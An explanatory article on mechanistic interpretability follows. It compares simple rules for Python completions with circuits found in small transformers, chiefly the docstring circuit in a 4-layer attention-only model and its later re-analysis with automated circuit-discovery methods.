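# How circuits for Python code in small transformers compare with the rules the models seem to follow

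## Behavioural rules, circuits and how to compare them

A transformer language model is a neural network that reads text and scores every possible next piece of text. When a model is trained on Python code, its completions seem to follow simple rules, such as closing the innermost bracket first, indenting the body of a loop and listing a function's arguments in order. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out from a network's weights and internal values which computation produces such behaviour. They usually explain a behaviour by identifying a circuit, a small set of the model's components and connections that together produce it.

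Correct completions alone do not show which computation the model performs. A rule here is a procedure that can be written in a few lines of code and would explain the correct answers. The model may follow the rule a Python programmer would give, or it may use a simpler method that matches the rule on every prompt tried so far. The two would then differ only on other prompts, often longer or more unusual ones.

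### Four rules and their shortcuts

A docstring is the block of text inside a Python function that documents it. In one common style each line begins with `:param` and the name of an argument, in the order of the function's definition. If the arguments are `load`, `size`, `files` and `last`, and the docstring has covered the first two, the next name is `files`. The rule is:

```
previous = argument named on the docstring line above
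i = position of previous in the definition
return the argument at position i + 1
```

In *A circuit for Python docstrings in a 4-layer attention-only transformer*, Heimersheim and Janiak (2023) listed two other procedures that produce the same argument name. One counts lines and puts the third argument on the third docstring line. The other suppresses any name that has already occurred twice, in the definition and in the docstring, and picks the earliest of the rest.

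Closing brackets in the right order calls for a stack, a list that grows and shrinks at one end only:

```
stack = empty
for each token so far:
    if it opens a bracket: put it on top of the stack
    if it closes a bracket: take the top one off
return the closing partner of the bracket on top
```

A simpler method returns the closing bracket that matches the most recent opening bracket, which is correct as long as no bracket has closed yet. Another estimates nesting depth from the share of opening brackets in the text so far. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) found this kind of averaging in a model with nearly all its weights at zero, as described in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*.

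For indentation, the rule concerns the line that follows a colon:

```
indent = number of leading spaces on the current line
if the current line ends in a colon: indent = indent + 4
return a new line with indent spaces
```

The indentation rule is incomplete, because a Python block can end after any statement and the text so far does not determine where. But after a colon, the next line must be indented further. The shortcut is to produce four spaces after every colon, which is correct for any loop that starts at the left margin.

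Looking up a variable can take several steps. In a program with the lines `k = 2`, `j = k` and `w = j`, the value of `w` is 2:

```
name = the queried variable; place = end of the program
repeat:
    find the last line before place that assigns to name
    if its right-hand side is a number: return the number
    name = its right-hand side; place = that line
```

Returning the number on the first line takes much less computation. Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025), in *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?*, trained a model on 17-line programs of this kind. Partway through training, the model mostly gave the number on line 1 or line 2 and was right 56 per cent of the time, because long chains of assignments tend to start near the top.

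### The parts of a transformer

A model receives text as tokens, which are words, fragments of words, punctuation marks or runs of spaces. How the text is divided can make a coding task easier. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) noted in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* that when a tokeniser merges whitespace, a single token can show how far a line is indented.

The model turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. The running vector at each token position is called the residual stream. Every layer reads from it and adds its own output, which stays available to later layers unless one of them cancels it. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into logits, one raw score for each token in its vocabulary, and then converts the logits into probabilities.

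Only attention heads move information between positions, and in these models they move it forward, from earlier tokens to later ones. Write *x<sub>i</sub>* for the residual stream at position *i*. A head computes a query *q<sub>i</sub>* from the position that receives information and a key *k<sub>j</sub>* from each position that could supply it. The dot products *q<sub>i</sub>* · *k<sub>j</sub>*, after a softmax step that makes them positive and sum to one, give the attention weights *A<sub>ij</sub>*. The head then adds

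*W<sub>O</sub>* Σ<sub>j</sub> *A<sub>ij</sub>* *W<sub>V</sub>* *x<sub>j</sub>*

to the residual stream at position *i*, where *W<sub>V</sub>* and *W<sub>O</sub>* are fixed matrices from training. Queries and keys therefore decide where a head attends, while *W<sub>V</sub>* and *W<sub>O</sub>* decide what it copies from there. Elhage and colleagues treat the two as separate circuits inside the head, QK and OV. A head's name gives its layer and its number within the layer, both counted from zero, so head 1.4 is the fifth head of the second layer.

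In most transformers, attention layers alternate with multilayer perceptron (MLP) layers. An MLP layer processes each position separately, passing that position's vector through neurons that can combine or threshold the information that attention heads have brought in. MLP layers hold about two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters, but Elhage and colleagues studied models without them because they had made far less progress in understanding MLP neurons than attention heads.

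Heads in different layers can work in sequence. A head in an early layer writes to the residual stream, and a later head reads that output through its query, key or value. The output changes where the later head attends if it is read through the query or key, and what the later head copies if it is read through the value.

The best-known product of such a sequence is the induction head, which continues a repeated pattern by raising the logit of B after A B … A. An earlier head records at each position which token came just before it. The induction head compares the current token, A, with these records. The match is at B, whose record is A, so the head attends to B and copies it. In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) define induction heads by their behaviour on repeated sequences of random tokens. The head must attend to the token that followed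 the earlier occurrence of the current token (prefix matching) and raise that token's logit (copying). Because the tokens are random, memorised word pairs cannot produce the effect.

An induction head is thus a short program, but not one of the four rules. On the third docstring line, the current token is `param`. An induction head alone would attend to the token after `param` on the line above and predict `size`, which is wrong. A model that applies the docstring rule needs further heads to get from `size` to the correct answer, `files`.

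### Patching, ablation and probes

Activation patching compares two runs of one model on prompts that differ in a single respect. Take the unfinished lines `print("hello` and `print('hello`. The closing quote must match the opening one, so the continuations are `")` and `')`. Gao and colleagues used pairs of this sort, with a tokeniser that treats each parenthesis and its quote as one token. The natural measure is the logit difference:

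LD = logit of `")` − logit of `')`

Suppose that LD is +4 on the double-quoted line and −4 on the single-quoted one. The experiment then runs as follows:

1. Run the model on the single-quoted line and save its internal values.
2. Run it on the double-quoted line, but overwrite one value, such as the output of one head at the last token, with the saved one.
3. Subtract the old LD from the new one.
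4. Repeat for every head, layer and position of interest.

If overwriting one head's output changes LD from +4 to −3, the last position got most of its information about the quote type from that output.

The direction of the swap affects what it shows, as Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) explain in *How to use and interpret activation patching*. Here the double-quoted line is the "clean" prompt, whose correct completion is under study. Overwriting its values with those of the other line shows which values the model needs to keep its answer. Inserting its values into the other line's run shows which are enough to restore that answer. These tests can disagree. If two heads both carry the quote type and either is enough, replacing one in the clean run changes nothing, but inserting either into the other run restores the answer. If the model needs both heads, replacing either one in the clean run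 changes the answer, but inserting only one into the other run doesn't restore it.

Patching also misses whatever the two prompts have in common. Both lines open a string, so patching doesn't detect a component that recognises an open string or one that raises both closing quotes above all other tokens. Gao and colleagues met this problem in a task about a variable's type. The two prompts in each pair used the same variable name, so patching missed the part of the circuit that copies the name.

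Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, recommend logit difference over other measures, partly because it also detects components that work against the right answer. Probability is a less consistent measure. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by one percentage point or by forty, depending on the starting probability. But logit difference can also mislead, because a patch that only damages the model can lower the logit of a confident wrong answer, which raises the difference as though the patch had restored something. Checking the two logits separately helps avoid this mistake.

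Ablation removes a component's contribution, and the result depends on what replaces it. For example, a number inside the model might be +1 after a double opening quote and −1 after a single one, and a later head might copy that number to the end of the string.

- Zero ablation sets the number to 0, and the model loses its preference.
- Mean ablation sets it to the average over a dataset. If seven in ten opening quotes there are double, the average is 0.4, and the model leans towards a double quote on every prompt.
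- Resample ablation takes the number from another prompt. If that prompt has a single quote, the number becomes −1 and the answer flips.

Resample ablation is the same operation as patching into the clean run. Heimersheim and Nanda generally prefer it because zero has no special meaning inside a network and values from real prompts tend to keep the model closer to its normal states. Gao and colleagues chose mean ablation instead because it also reveals parts of a circuit that do not vary within a pair of prompts.

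A probe is a simple classifier or regression that researchers train to read a quantity from a model's internal values. In the quote example, it would take the residual stream at `hello` and predict whether the string opened with a single or a double quote. High accuracy would mean that the information has reached that position, but not necessarily that later layers use it. To test whether they do, researchers would intervene by changing the part of the vector that the probe reads and checking whether LD changes.

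### Four questions about a circuit

A circuit can match a rule in some respects and miss it in others. Four questions keep these apart:

1. Does the circuit reproduce the model's answers?
2. Does the model fail without it?
3. Does it hold and use the rule's intermediate quantities?
4. Does it agree with the rule on inputs where the rule and cheaper methods part?

Researchers test whether a circuit reproduces the model's answers by keeping the circuit and ablating everything else. Heimersheim and Nanda rate a circuit that recovers 80 per cent of performance with 1 per cent of the components above one that recovers 90 per cent with 10 per cent. They also warn that some heads consistently make the right answer less likely. A circuit that leaves out those heads, along with half of the helpful ones, can appear to recover the model's full performance. The test is also a weak test of a rule, since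 a circuit that only counts docstring lines would pass when tested on ordinary docstrings.

The converse experiment removes the circuit and leaves the rest of the model in place. A small effect does not prove that the model doesn't use the circuit. Some models contain backup heads that take over when another head fails, and Heimersheim and Nanda cite a case in which the backup compensated for about 70 per cent of the loss. Duplication can mislead even without backups. Suppose two heads each add 0.5 to LD and nothing else contributes. Ablating either one to zero leaves LD at 0.5, so the answer stays the same. Patching either one with a value of −1 from another prompt gives −0.5, which flips the answer. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) proves that, for an idealised model with any number of components from two upwards, there are cases in which patching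 any one component flips the answer but ablating any one does not.

Checking for a rule's intermediate quantities comes closest to testing whether the model runs the rule. In the stack rule, the intermediate quantity is the stack. In the lookup rule, it is the current name, which changes at each step. Causal abstraction, a formal theory of when an algorithm correctly describes a network, supplies a test. For example, one program is `a = 3`, `b = 7`, `c = a` and a second is `a = 5`, `b = 9`, `c = b`, and both are queried for `c`. After one step, the lookup rule's current name is `a` in the first program and `b` in the second. If `b` replaces `a` in the rule's run on the first program, the rule returns 7. The matching change in the network is to copy the activation that supposedly holds the name from the second run into the first. If the network then outputs 7, this supports the claim that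 the activation holds a name which later layers look up. An output of 9 suggests that the activation already carried the second program's final answer, and an output of 3 suggests that the prediction does not depend on the activation.

*MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, compares the network's output after such a swap with the rule's output after the same swap, which it calls the counterfactual label. The proportion of swaps on which the two agree is the interchange intervention accuracy, which *Causal Abstraction* (2023) defines formally and *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) uses as its measure of faithfulness. If the accuracy is 100 per cent, the rule is an exact abstraction of the network, in the terms of *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024); if it is lower, the rule is an approximate abstraction to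 that degree. The accuracy applies only to one pairing of the rule's variables with particular activations and to one set of inputs, so a low score may mean only that the researchers tested the wrong activations.

That leaves the inputs on which a rule and its shortcut give different answers. One for each rule is enough to show the idea:

| Input | Rule's answer | Shortcut's answer |
|---|---|---|
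| Arguments `path, mode, load, size, files, last`; the docstring has named `load` and `size` | `files` | `load` (third line, third argument) |
| `[(a)` | `]` | `)` |
| A `for` line that is itself indented by four spaces | eight spaces | four spaces |
| `a = 3`, `b = 7`, `c = b`; query `c` | 7 | 3 |

The kind of error can suggest how a model reached its answer. A model that answers 3 in the last row has probably used the first-line shortcut, while one that answers 5 has merely failed. Correct answers are harder to interpret, because a model can contain both a rule and a shortcut. Heimersheim and Janiak were "quite certain" that their model both follows the docstring rule and counts lines to some degree, and added extra arguments to their prompts to study the rule by itself.

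Such inputs also test the account of the circuit, since a correct account should predict the model's mistakes. Elhage and colleagues give an early example from one-layer models. A single head that raises the scores of "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" must, because of its structure, also raise those of "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". The researchers frequently observed errors of this type.

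## Patching experiments on a small pretrained model: the Python docstring circuit

*A circuit for Python docstrings in a 4-layer attention-only transformer* looks for the docstring rule in a small model trained only to predict the next token of ordinary text. Neel Nanda, who supervised the project, had trained the model on about 22 billion tokens of natural language and Python code, roughly 4 billion of them Python, and released it as one of a set of open-source toy models. It has four layers of attention heads, no MLP layers and a residual stream 512 numbers wide.

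Heimersheim and Janiak chose docstrings after searching the code data for passages on which this four-layer model did much better than a similar three-layer model. Docstrings were the clearest example. The mechanism they found needs only three levels of heads, each reading the output of the level below, so a three-layer model could in principle hold it. One of them later attributed the gap between the two models to coincidence and expected a three-layer model with more heads or a wider residual stream to learn the task. Nanda thought that his three-layer model might have had too little data or capacity. Three-layer models that also have MLP layers can do the task, and Heimersheim and Janiak had some initial success in finding similar circuits in them.

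### Separating the rule from its shortcuts

The prompts use random words as argument names and descriptions, so the model gets little help from names that often occur together in real code. On plain prompts, such as the one with the arguments `load`, `size`, `files` and `last`, the model predicts the next argument name correctly about 75 per cent of the time. It does about as well on Google-style docstrings, which the authors did not study further.

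That figure does not show which procedure the model uses, because line counting and suppressing repeated names would also give the right name on these prompts. Heimersheim and Janiak were surprised to find the model using both the docstring rule and line counting, since either is enough for the task, but they did not investigate why it uses both. A brief check suggested that line counting was less robust than the docstring rule and generalised less well.

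To isolate the rule, which they called "docstring induction", they used definitions with extra names. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, print one of these longer prompts. With the argument names used here, it would read:

```
def f(self, path, mode, load, size, files, last):
    """document string example

    :param load: performance analysis
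    :param size: pattern design
    :param
```

The rule still gives `files` here, while line counting gives `load` and the suppression of repeated names gives `path`.

The model picks `files` on 56 per cent of these prompts, against 17 per cent for choosing at random among the six names. On average, the logit of the right name is only 0.5 above that of the highest-scoring wrong name, and a difference of 0.5 makes one name about 1.6 times as probable as the other. The authors had expected lower accuracy than on the plain task, because the prompt is odd and its answer less clear. Line counting may also contribute, since any part of the model that counts lines now favours `load`, but the two accuracy figures cannot separate these causes.

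### How the circuit gets from `size` to `files`

The circuit copies the name `size` to two positions by separate routes and then checks for a match. The final position is the last `param`, where the model has to predict the next name.

1. In the definition, head 1.4 copies `size` to the comma after it, and head 2.0 copies it from the comma to the position of `files`. That position now holds two names, its own and the one before it.
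2. In the docstring, head 0.2 records at `size` that the token before it was `param`. Head 1.4, working at the final position, uses this record to attend to `size` and copies the name there.
3. Heads 3.0 and 3.6 compare the name at the final position with the names that the definition's positions hold. The best match is at `files`, which holds `size` as its predecessor. The two heads attend there and copy `files` to the final position, which raises its logit.

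Head 1.4 therefore appears twice, with a different job each time. Heimersheim and Janiak called heads 3.0 and 3.6 the argument mover heads.

The match in the third step depends on the queries and keys of those two heads. *Docstring official*, a documentation page for the interpretability software AutoCircuit, lists the connections that Heimersheim specified for the circuit. The output of head 1.4 at the final position enters the queries of heads 3.0 and 3.6, the output of head 2.0 at `files` enters their keys, and the token `files` itself enters their values.

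A simplified calculation shows what the match requires. Let *e* be the vector for `size`, and let *M*<sub>1.4</sub> and *M*<sub>2.0</sub> be the products *W<sub>O</sub>* *W<sub>V</sub>* for heads 1.4 and 2.0, the matrices that turn what a head reads into what it writes. Suppose that each head attends only to the token it copies, and leave out normalisation and everything else in the residual stream. The final position then receives *M*<sub>1.4</sub> *e*, and the position of `files` receives *M*<sub>2.0</sub> *M*<sub>1.4</sub> *e*. If *W<sub>Q</sub>* and *W<sub>K</sub>* are the query and key matrices of head 3.0, its attention score for `files` is

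(*W<sub>Q</sub>* *M*<sub>1.4</sub> *e*) · (*W<sub>K</sub>* *M*<sub>2.0</sub> *M*<sub>1.4</sub> *e*)

If the same copying happens throughout the definition, the position of `last` holds the name `files`, and the vector for `files` replaces the second *e* in that position's score. The head finds the right argument if its matrices give higher scores to two vectors from the same name than to two from different names.

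This resembles an induction head that predicts `files` after `size`, but a comma separates the two names in the definition, so carrying `size` forward takes two heads.

### Three sets of corrupted prompts

The evidence for this account comes from activation patching. Heimersheim and Janiak made three kinds of corrupted prompt by replacing certain names with random words, leaving the keywords, the punctuation and the word `param` unchanged. They patched activations from these prompts into runs on normal prompts, in batches of 50. They also patched in the opposite direction, and published the plots that contained all the information.

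For each corruption, they first overwrote the residual stream at one position and one layer at a time, which shows where the information is at each layer. They then overwrote the output of one head at one position at a time to find which heads had moved the information.

| Names replaced by random words | Where the model needs the information | Heads that move it |
|---|---|---|
| `files` in the definition | at `files` up to layer 3, then at the final position | 3.0 and 3.6 |
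| `load` and `size` in the definition | at `size`; after layer 1, mainly at the comma that follows; after layer 2, at `files`; after layer 3, at the final position | 1.4, 2.0, 3.0 and 3.6 |
| `load` and `size` in the docstring | at `size` in the docstring; after layer 1, at the final position | 1.4 |

The first corruption removes the answer. Overwriting the residual stream at `files` reduced performance by almost the same amount whether it was done before layer 0, 1, 2 or 3. After layer 3, only the final position mattered. Some head in layer 3 must therefore copy the name from `files` to the final position, and heads 3.0 and 3.6 had by far the largest effects. Their attention weights agree with this, since from the final position both heads attend to all the argument names but about twice as strongly to `files` as to the others. The authors considered this mild preference consistent with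 the small average logit difference.

The second corruption tests how the model tells `files` apart from the other names. After layer 1, most of the information about `size` that mattered was at the comma, though the position of `size` still had some effect. Only head 1.4 wrote much of this information to the comma, and only head 2.0 wrote it to `files`. Each head attends strongly to the token just before its own position, so the name moves forward one token at a time. The authors called them "fuzzy" previous-token heads because they also attend to tokens slightly further back and sometimes to the current one. This may affect the last step, since the position of `files` could pick up traces of names other than `size`.

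Replacing `load` in the definition had only a small effect in this experiment. In the docstring, changing `load` had no effect, and only the last documented name, `size`, mattered. This counts against both shortcuts as explanations of the isolated behaviour. A model that only counted lines would not depend on any name in the docstring, and one that kept track of every documented name would depend on `load` as well as `size`. The docstring rule, like the circuit, uses only the name on the line above.

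Head 1.4 copied the last documented name to the final position by attending from there to `size` in the docstring, the word that followed the previous `param`. This is how an induction head behaves, but none of the three corruptions could reveal the earlier head on which it relies. The earlier head carries the information that `param` came before `size`, and `param` is the same in every prompt. The authors therefore replaced the `param` before `size` in a quick extra experiment and inspected the attention patterns of the layer 0 heads. Head 0.2 was important and had the right pattern, but they were less confident about it than about the rest of the circuit.

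The choice of replacement word can affect the result of such an experiment. The authors once swapped `param` for `arg`, thinking the two were equivalent, but found that head 0.2 treats certain tokens, including `param`, differently from others. The model also handles `self` differently from the other argument names. Replacing one of these special words with an ordinary one therefore changes more than the name under study.

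### Head 1.4 in the definition and in the docstring

At the comma in the definition, head 1.4 attends to the previous token. At the final `param`, it attends to the token that followed the previous `param`. These could be two effects of one behaviour, so Heimersheim and Janiak tested the head on very short prompts. Each prompt contained the marker that opens every text, a chosen token, three different random words and the chosen token again. At this repeated token, a pure induction head would attend to the first random word, and a pure previous-token head would attend to the third.

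The result depended on the chosen token:

- With `param`, the head attended like an induction head. It did the same with a line break followed by six spaces, which has a similar role in another docstring style.
- With a comma, it attended mostly to the comma itself and a few tokens back.
- With an equals sign, the pattern was similar, with less attention to the current token.
- With most other words, such as `lemon` or `oil`, it attended only to the opening marker, which the authors interpreted as inactivity.

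Head 1.4's behaviour depends on more than the current token. When an equals sign replaced the third word, just before the second comma, the head seemed to switch to induction at that comma. The authors believed that this helps with default values, as in `size=None, files="/home"`, where the token before the comma is `None`, which doesn't help to find the next argument. An induction head would instead attend to `size`, which comes right after the previous comma, so by switching to induction, head 1.4 could still bring the right name to the comma.

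How the head switches between the two remained an open question. It also has further roles on ordinary code, including some that concern indentation.

Describing the circuit as a set of heads can therefore hide part of the mechanism. Knowing that the circuit contains head 1.4 is not enough to determine whether the head links arguments in the definition, finds the latest one in the docstring, or does both. In this case, patching each position separately made it possible to distinguish the two roles.

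### How the circuit finds the latest docstring line

On the third docstring line, an ordinary induction head should attend equally to `load` and `size`, because both follow an earlier `param`. Head 1.4 attends much more to `size`, the correct choice, so it must have some information about which of the two came later.

Head 1.4's attention hardly changed when Heimersheim and Janiak swapped the positional embeddings of `load` and `size` in the docstring before they reached the head. These embeddings, vectors that the model adds to each token to mark its place in the text, are the obvious source of positional information. Swapping them for whole lines also made little difference, as did allowing for positional information that might have passed through the heads of layer 0.

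The other source of positional information is the causal mask, which keeps attention heads from attending to later tokens. Head 0.4 gives about the same score to every token it can attend to. Since its attention weights sum to one, each weight shrinks as more tokens become available. If the scores were exactly equal, the marker at the start of the text would receive a weight of 1/40 from the fortieth position and 1/48 from the forty-eighth. The head's output therefore indicates a token's position without using positional embeddings.

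Exchanging the attention patterns of head 0.4 at the two docstring names reversed head 1.4's preference, so that it attended more to `load`. Exchanging the positional embeddings at the same two places barely affected that preference. The result is good evidence that head 0.4 supplies the signal, because exchanging its attention patterns changed the preference in the predicted direction instead of merely weakening it.

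The docstring rule refers to the line above, while head 0.4 provides a number that falls gradually along the text. In the idealised case, the weights at positions 40 and 48 are 0.025 and 0.021. At positions 400 and 408, they are 0.00250 and 0.00245, which are much harder to tell apart. The circuit might therefore confuse neighbouring docstring lines more often when the function comes late in a long file. This is an inference from the mechanism, and the short prompts in the patching experiments do not test it.

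### Two supporting heads

Head 0.5 appears in most of the patching results. Overwriting its output at `size` or `files` in the definition, or at `size` in the docstring, changes the logit difference by up to 1.1, which is more than the average margin of 0.5. The head's main function is to transform each token's embedding into a form that later heads use. It resembles a duplicate-token head, one that attends to earlier copies of the current token, but when the authors forced it to attend only to the current token throughout the prompt, the logit difference fell by less than 0.1. Attending to an earlier copy makes little difference because the copy has nearly the same embedding. In the calculation above, *e* would have to include the head's output.

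Head 1.2 is a duplicate-token head with a smaller effect. At a name in the docstring, it divides its attention between that name, its earlier copy in the definition and the opening marker. A name in the definition has no earlier copy, so the opening marker receives a larger share. The argument mover heads attend mainly to names in the definition, with a small extra peak at `size` in the docstring. The height of this peak depends on how much attention head 1.2 gives to the opening marker. Heimersheim and Janiak suggested that head 1.2 steers the argument movers away from the docstring, so that the model repeats `size` less often.

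They called this explanation plausible but noted that the effects were small. Overwriting the head's output at the docstring names lowered the logit difference by 0.12, and doing so at `files` lowered it by 0.20. The same patch at `load` and `size` in the definition raised it by 0.05. The head somewhat resembles the shortcut that suppresses repeated names, but it acts on where other heads attend and does not by itself pick `files` over `path`.

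### Keeping the circuit and replacing the other heads

The circuit has eight heads. Heads 1.4, 2.0, 3.0 and 3.6 move the argument names, and heads 0.2, 0.4, 0.5 and 1.2 support them. Heimersheim and Janiak tested whether these eight were enough for the task by replacing the output of each remaining head with its output on corrupted prompts. They then added heads back to see how much accuracy would rise.

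| Heads left in place | Right answers |
|---|---|
| The circuit (eight heads) | 42% |
| The circuit and head 1.0 | 48% |
| The circuit and heads 1.0, 0.1 and 2.3 | 58% |
| The full model | 56% |
| All heads except 0.0 and 2.2 | 72% |

The circuit scores 25 percentage points above the chance level of 17 per cent, and the full model scores 39 points above it, so the circuit recovers almost two thirds of the model's advantage over guessing. The model reaches 72 per cent without heads 0.0 and 2.2, and the circuit recovers less than half of that larger advantage. The authors estimated that the circuit recovers up to half of the model's performance.

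The 58 per cent figure needs similar care. The eleven heads do slightly better than the complete model, but they leave out some of its useful parts as well as heads 0.0 and 2.2, which lower its accuracy. In the second patching experiment, overwriting the output of head 2.2 had already improved the logit difference. Heimersheim and Nanda cite this study when they warn about such negative heads, and they describe the problem as unsolved.

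The three extra heads also add little to the explanation. Heads 1.0 and 2.3 become relevant only when most of the others are disabled. Head 1.0 seems to be another fuzzy previous-token head, while head 2.3 attends equally to all the arguments in the definition, so it does not single out the right one. Head 0.1 behaves somewhat like head 1.2, but the authors did not understand what it does. They found only small gains from adding any further head.

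The evidence for two of the original eight heads comes from elsewhere. Conmy and colleagues point out in their automated re-analysis that heads 0.2 and 0.4 are not relevant on this set of prompts. These heads handle the word `param` and the distance from the start of the text, which stay the same when the argument names change, so their output on a corrupted prompt is about as useful as their normal output. The 42 per cent is therefore evidence for including the other six heads, but little evidence for or against these two. The authors still considered both essential, and expected that finding them and any others like them would require prompts without the docstring format.

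Heimersheim and Nanda advise using a wide range of prompts for a final test of this kind, so that every quantity in the proposed circuit varies. By that standard the test was narrow. It was also coarse, because each head kept all its connections and worked at every position, so head 1.4 might have helped in ways that the proposed mechanism does not include. Heimersheim and Janiak named testing the individual connections as a next step, but they lacked the software at the time.

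### What the circuit computes

Written in the same form as the docstring rule, the mechanism would be:

```
previous = argument named on the latest docstring line
for each name in the definition:
    attach the name that comes before it
return the name to which previous is attached
```

The circuit and the rule share the same first line, which finds the last documented name. The patching results support it well, since that name reaches the final position and the earlier one has no effect. The rule then finds the name's position in the definition and adds one. The circuit instead attaches names to their successors and searches for a match, without using a position number. This gives the same answer as long as the argument names are all different, as Python requires.

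The circuit differs from a program mainly in precision. A program returns `files` every time, while the argument mover heads spread their attention over all the names and favour `files` by about two to one. This raises the correct logit modestly, and other parts of the model can outweigh the increase. The model answers wrongly on 44 per cent of the longer prompts, but it may have followed the same procedure on those as on the prompts it got right.

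The evidence about the intermediate name is also incomplete. The corrupted prompts contained random words, so the patches show only that the model loses the right answer when it loses `size`. A stronger test would replace `size` at the final position with another argument, for example by taking the output of head 1.4 from a prompt whose last documented name is `files`. If the circuit works as described, the model should then favour `last`.

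The circuit explains one of at least two procedures in the model. Another is line counting, which the authors hid through their choice of prompts, and they did not trace the heads responsible for it. Both procedures may contribute to the model's accuracy of about 75 per cent on the plain task.

A docstring that skips an argument could distinguish the circuit from line counting and from suppressing repeated names, without any change to the definition. Suppose the arguments are `load`, `size`, `files` and `last`, and the docstring has named `load` and then `files`. The circuit should favour `last`, line counting would favour `files`, and suppressing repeated names would favour `size`. These predictions are again inferences, as is a possible weakness with type annotations such as `size: int, files: list`. There the token before the comma is `int`, so head 1.4 would attach the wrong word to `files`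 unless it switched to induction, as it seems to do after an equals sign.

Readers of the study found another case that its experiments do not cover. The circuit predicts the token two places after `size` in the definition, and one reader asked why it does not do the same in the docstring. In the line `:param size: pattern design`, that token is `pattern`. If heads 1.4 and 2.0 also carried `size` forward there, heads 3.0 and 3.6 would find a second match and copy `pattern`.

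One author replied that their patching could not answer the question, because copying that word would be equally bad on the clean and the corrupted prompts. Their measure would not detect it either, since it compares the right name only with other argument names. As possible explanations, he suggested that head 1.4 might respond to some sign that it is inside a function definition, perhaps through an earlier head that attends to `def`, or that head 1.2 might keep the argument movers away from repeated names. He was unsure how important head 1.2 was.

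The short-prompt experiments suggest a simpler possibility. Head 1.4 attended to the previous tokens at a comma but was inactive at most other words, and in the docstring a colon follows `size`. If the head is also inactive at colons, it does not copy `size` forward, and no second match arises. This is a guess, because the paper reports no result for colons. Running the same short prompts with a colon as the chosen token would test it.

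## Later tests of the docstring circuit

The docstring circuit soon became a test case for software that searches for circuits automatically. To judge such software, researchers need a task whose circuit someone has already worked out by hand. The docstring model is small enough to search quickly, and Heimersheim and Janiak had published their prompts. Their circuit became the reference answer, although they had tested only its heads, not the individual connections between them.

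### Removing connections one at a time

Conmy and colleagues, including Heimersheim, wrote a search algorithm, ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery). A researcher chooses the task, the prompts and the level of detail, and ACDC then selects the connections. In the docstring model, a typical connection runs from the output of one head to the query, key or value of a later one. The full model has 1,377 connections.

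To remove a connection, ACDC gives the later head the value that the earlier head produces on a corrupted prompt, where random words replace the argument names in both the definition and the docstring. Other heads still receive the normal value. The search works backwards from the model's output:

```
kept = all connections
for each component, from the output back to the input:
    for each connection into that component:
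        trial = kept without this connection
        if KL(model, trial) - KL(model, kept) < threshold:
            kept = trial
return kept
```

KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. If the full model gives token *t* the probability *p*(*t*) and the reduced model gives it *q*(*t*), the divergence is

Σ<sub>t</sub> *p*(*t*) log(*p*(*t*) / *q*(*t*))

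The divergence is zero when the two models agree exactly. Suppose that only two names are possible and the full model gives the right one a probability of 0.6. The divergence is 0.02 if the reduced model gives that name a probability of 0.5, and about 1.1 if it gives 0.05.

ACDC can also use the logit difference as its objective, keeping a connection only if removing it lowers the logit difference by at least the threshold. This favours circuits that do the task well, even if they do it better than the model, while KL divergence favours circuits that reproduce the model's predictions, including its uncertainty.

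Conmy and colleagues compared three ACDC runs with two versions of the hand-made circuit. One version keeps the eight heads and all the connections between them, as in the original test. The other keeps only the 37 connections that the proposed mechanism needs.

| Connections kept | Number | KL divergence from the model | Mean logit difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 1,377 | 0 | 0.48 |
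| Eight heads, all connections | 464 | 0.83 | −0.62 |
| Hand-made circuit | 37 | 1.1 | −1.6 |
| ACDC with KL divergence, threshold 0.095 | 34 | 1.2 | −1.7 |
| ACDC with KL divergence, threshold 0.005 | 258 | 0.33 | 0.58 |
| ACDC with logit difference, threshold 0.067 | 98 | 0.67 | 0.32 |

The 34-connection circuit closely resembles the hand-made one. It contains heads 0.5, 1.4, 2.0, 3.0 and 3.6, as well as head 1.0, which Heimersheim and Janiak had added later to raise accuracy. They had not worked out how head 1.0 fitted in, and ACDC identified its connections. The circuit lacks head 1.2, which has only a supporting role and appears in both larger circuits. It also lacks heads 0.2 and 0.4, whose output hardly depends on the argument names.

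But the two small circuits also perform about equally badly. With a mean logit difference of −1.6, the right name is typically about a fifth as probable as the highest-scoring wrong one. The 37 connections do not reproduce the model's behaviour when all the other connections carry information from a corrupted prompt, though they may well be the most important ones for the task.

The larger circuits do much better. The 98-connection circuit from the run that used logit difference outperforms the eight fully connected heads on both measures, with 79 per cent fewer connections. At least 61 of its connections are not among the 37 hand-made ones and have no role in the original explanation. The same is true of at least 221 connections in the 258-connection circuit. This larger circuit also has a higher logit difference than the full model, so it probably leaves out some components that work against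 the right answer. Conmy and colleagues warn that searches which optimise a single measure tend to miss such components.

The threshold has a large effect because ACDC applies it to each removal separately. At a threshold of 0.095, ACDC can delete many connections with little damage from each deletion, but the damage adds up. By the end of that run, it had deleted 1,343 connections and the divergence had reached 1.2.

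Conmy and colleagues compared search methods at a range of thresholds. At each one, they recorded the proportion of connections on the hand-made list that the search found and the proportion of other connections it included by mistake. They plotted one against the other and measured the area under the curve, which is 1 for a perfect ranking and 0.5 for a random one. ACDC scored 0.982 with KL divergence and 0.972 with logit difference. The paper's text, however, describes logit difference as the better objective for docstrings, so it is uncertain which works better. Both scores are high, but they measure agreement with the hand-made list, whose connections account for little of the model's performance.

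### Contextual decomposition

A second search method selects whole heads instead of connections. Hsu, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Automated Circuit Discovery in Transformers Using Contextual Decomposition*, split a head's output into two parts. The "irrelevant" part is its average over corrupted prompts, and the "relevant" part is the deviation from that average on the current prompt. They then use a set of rules to carry both parts through the later layers and calculate how much of a later activation comes from the relevant part.

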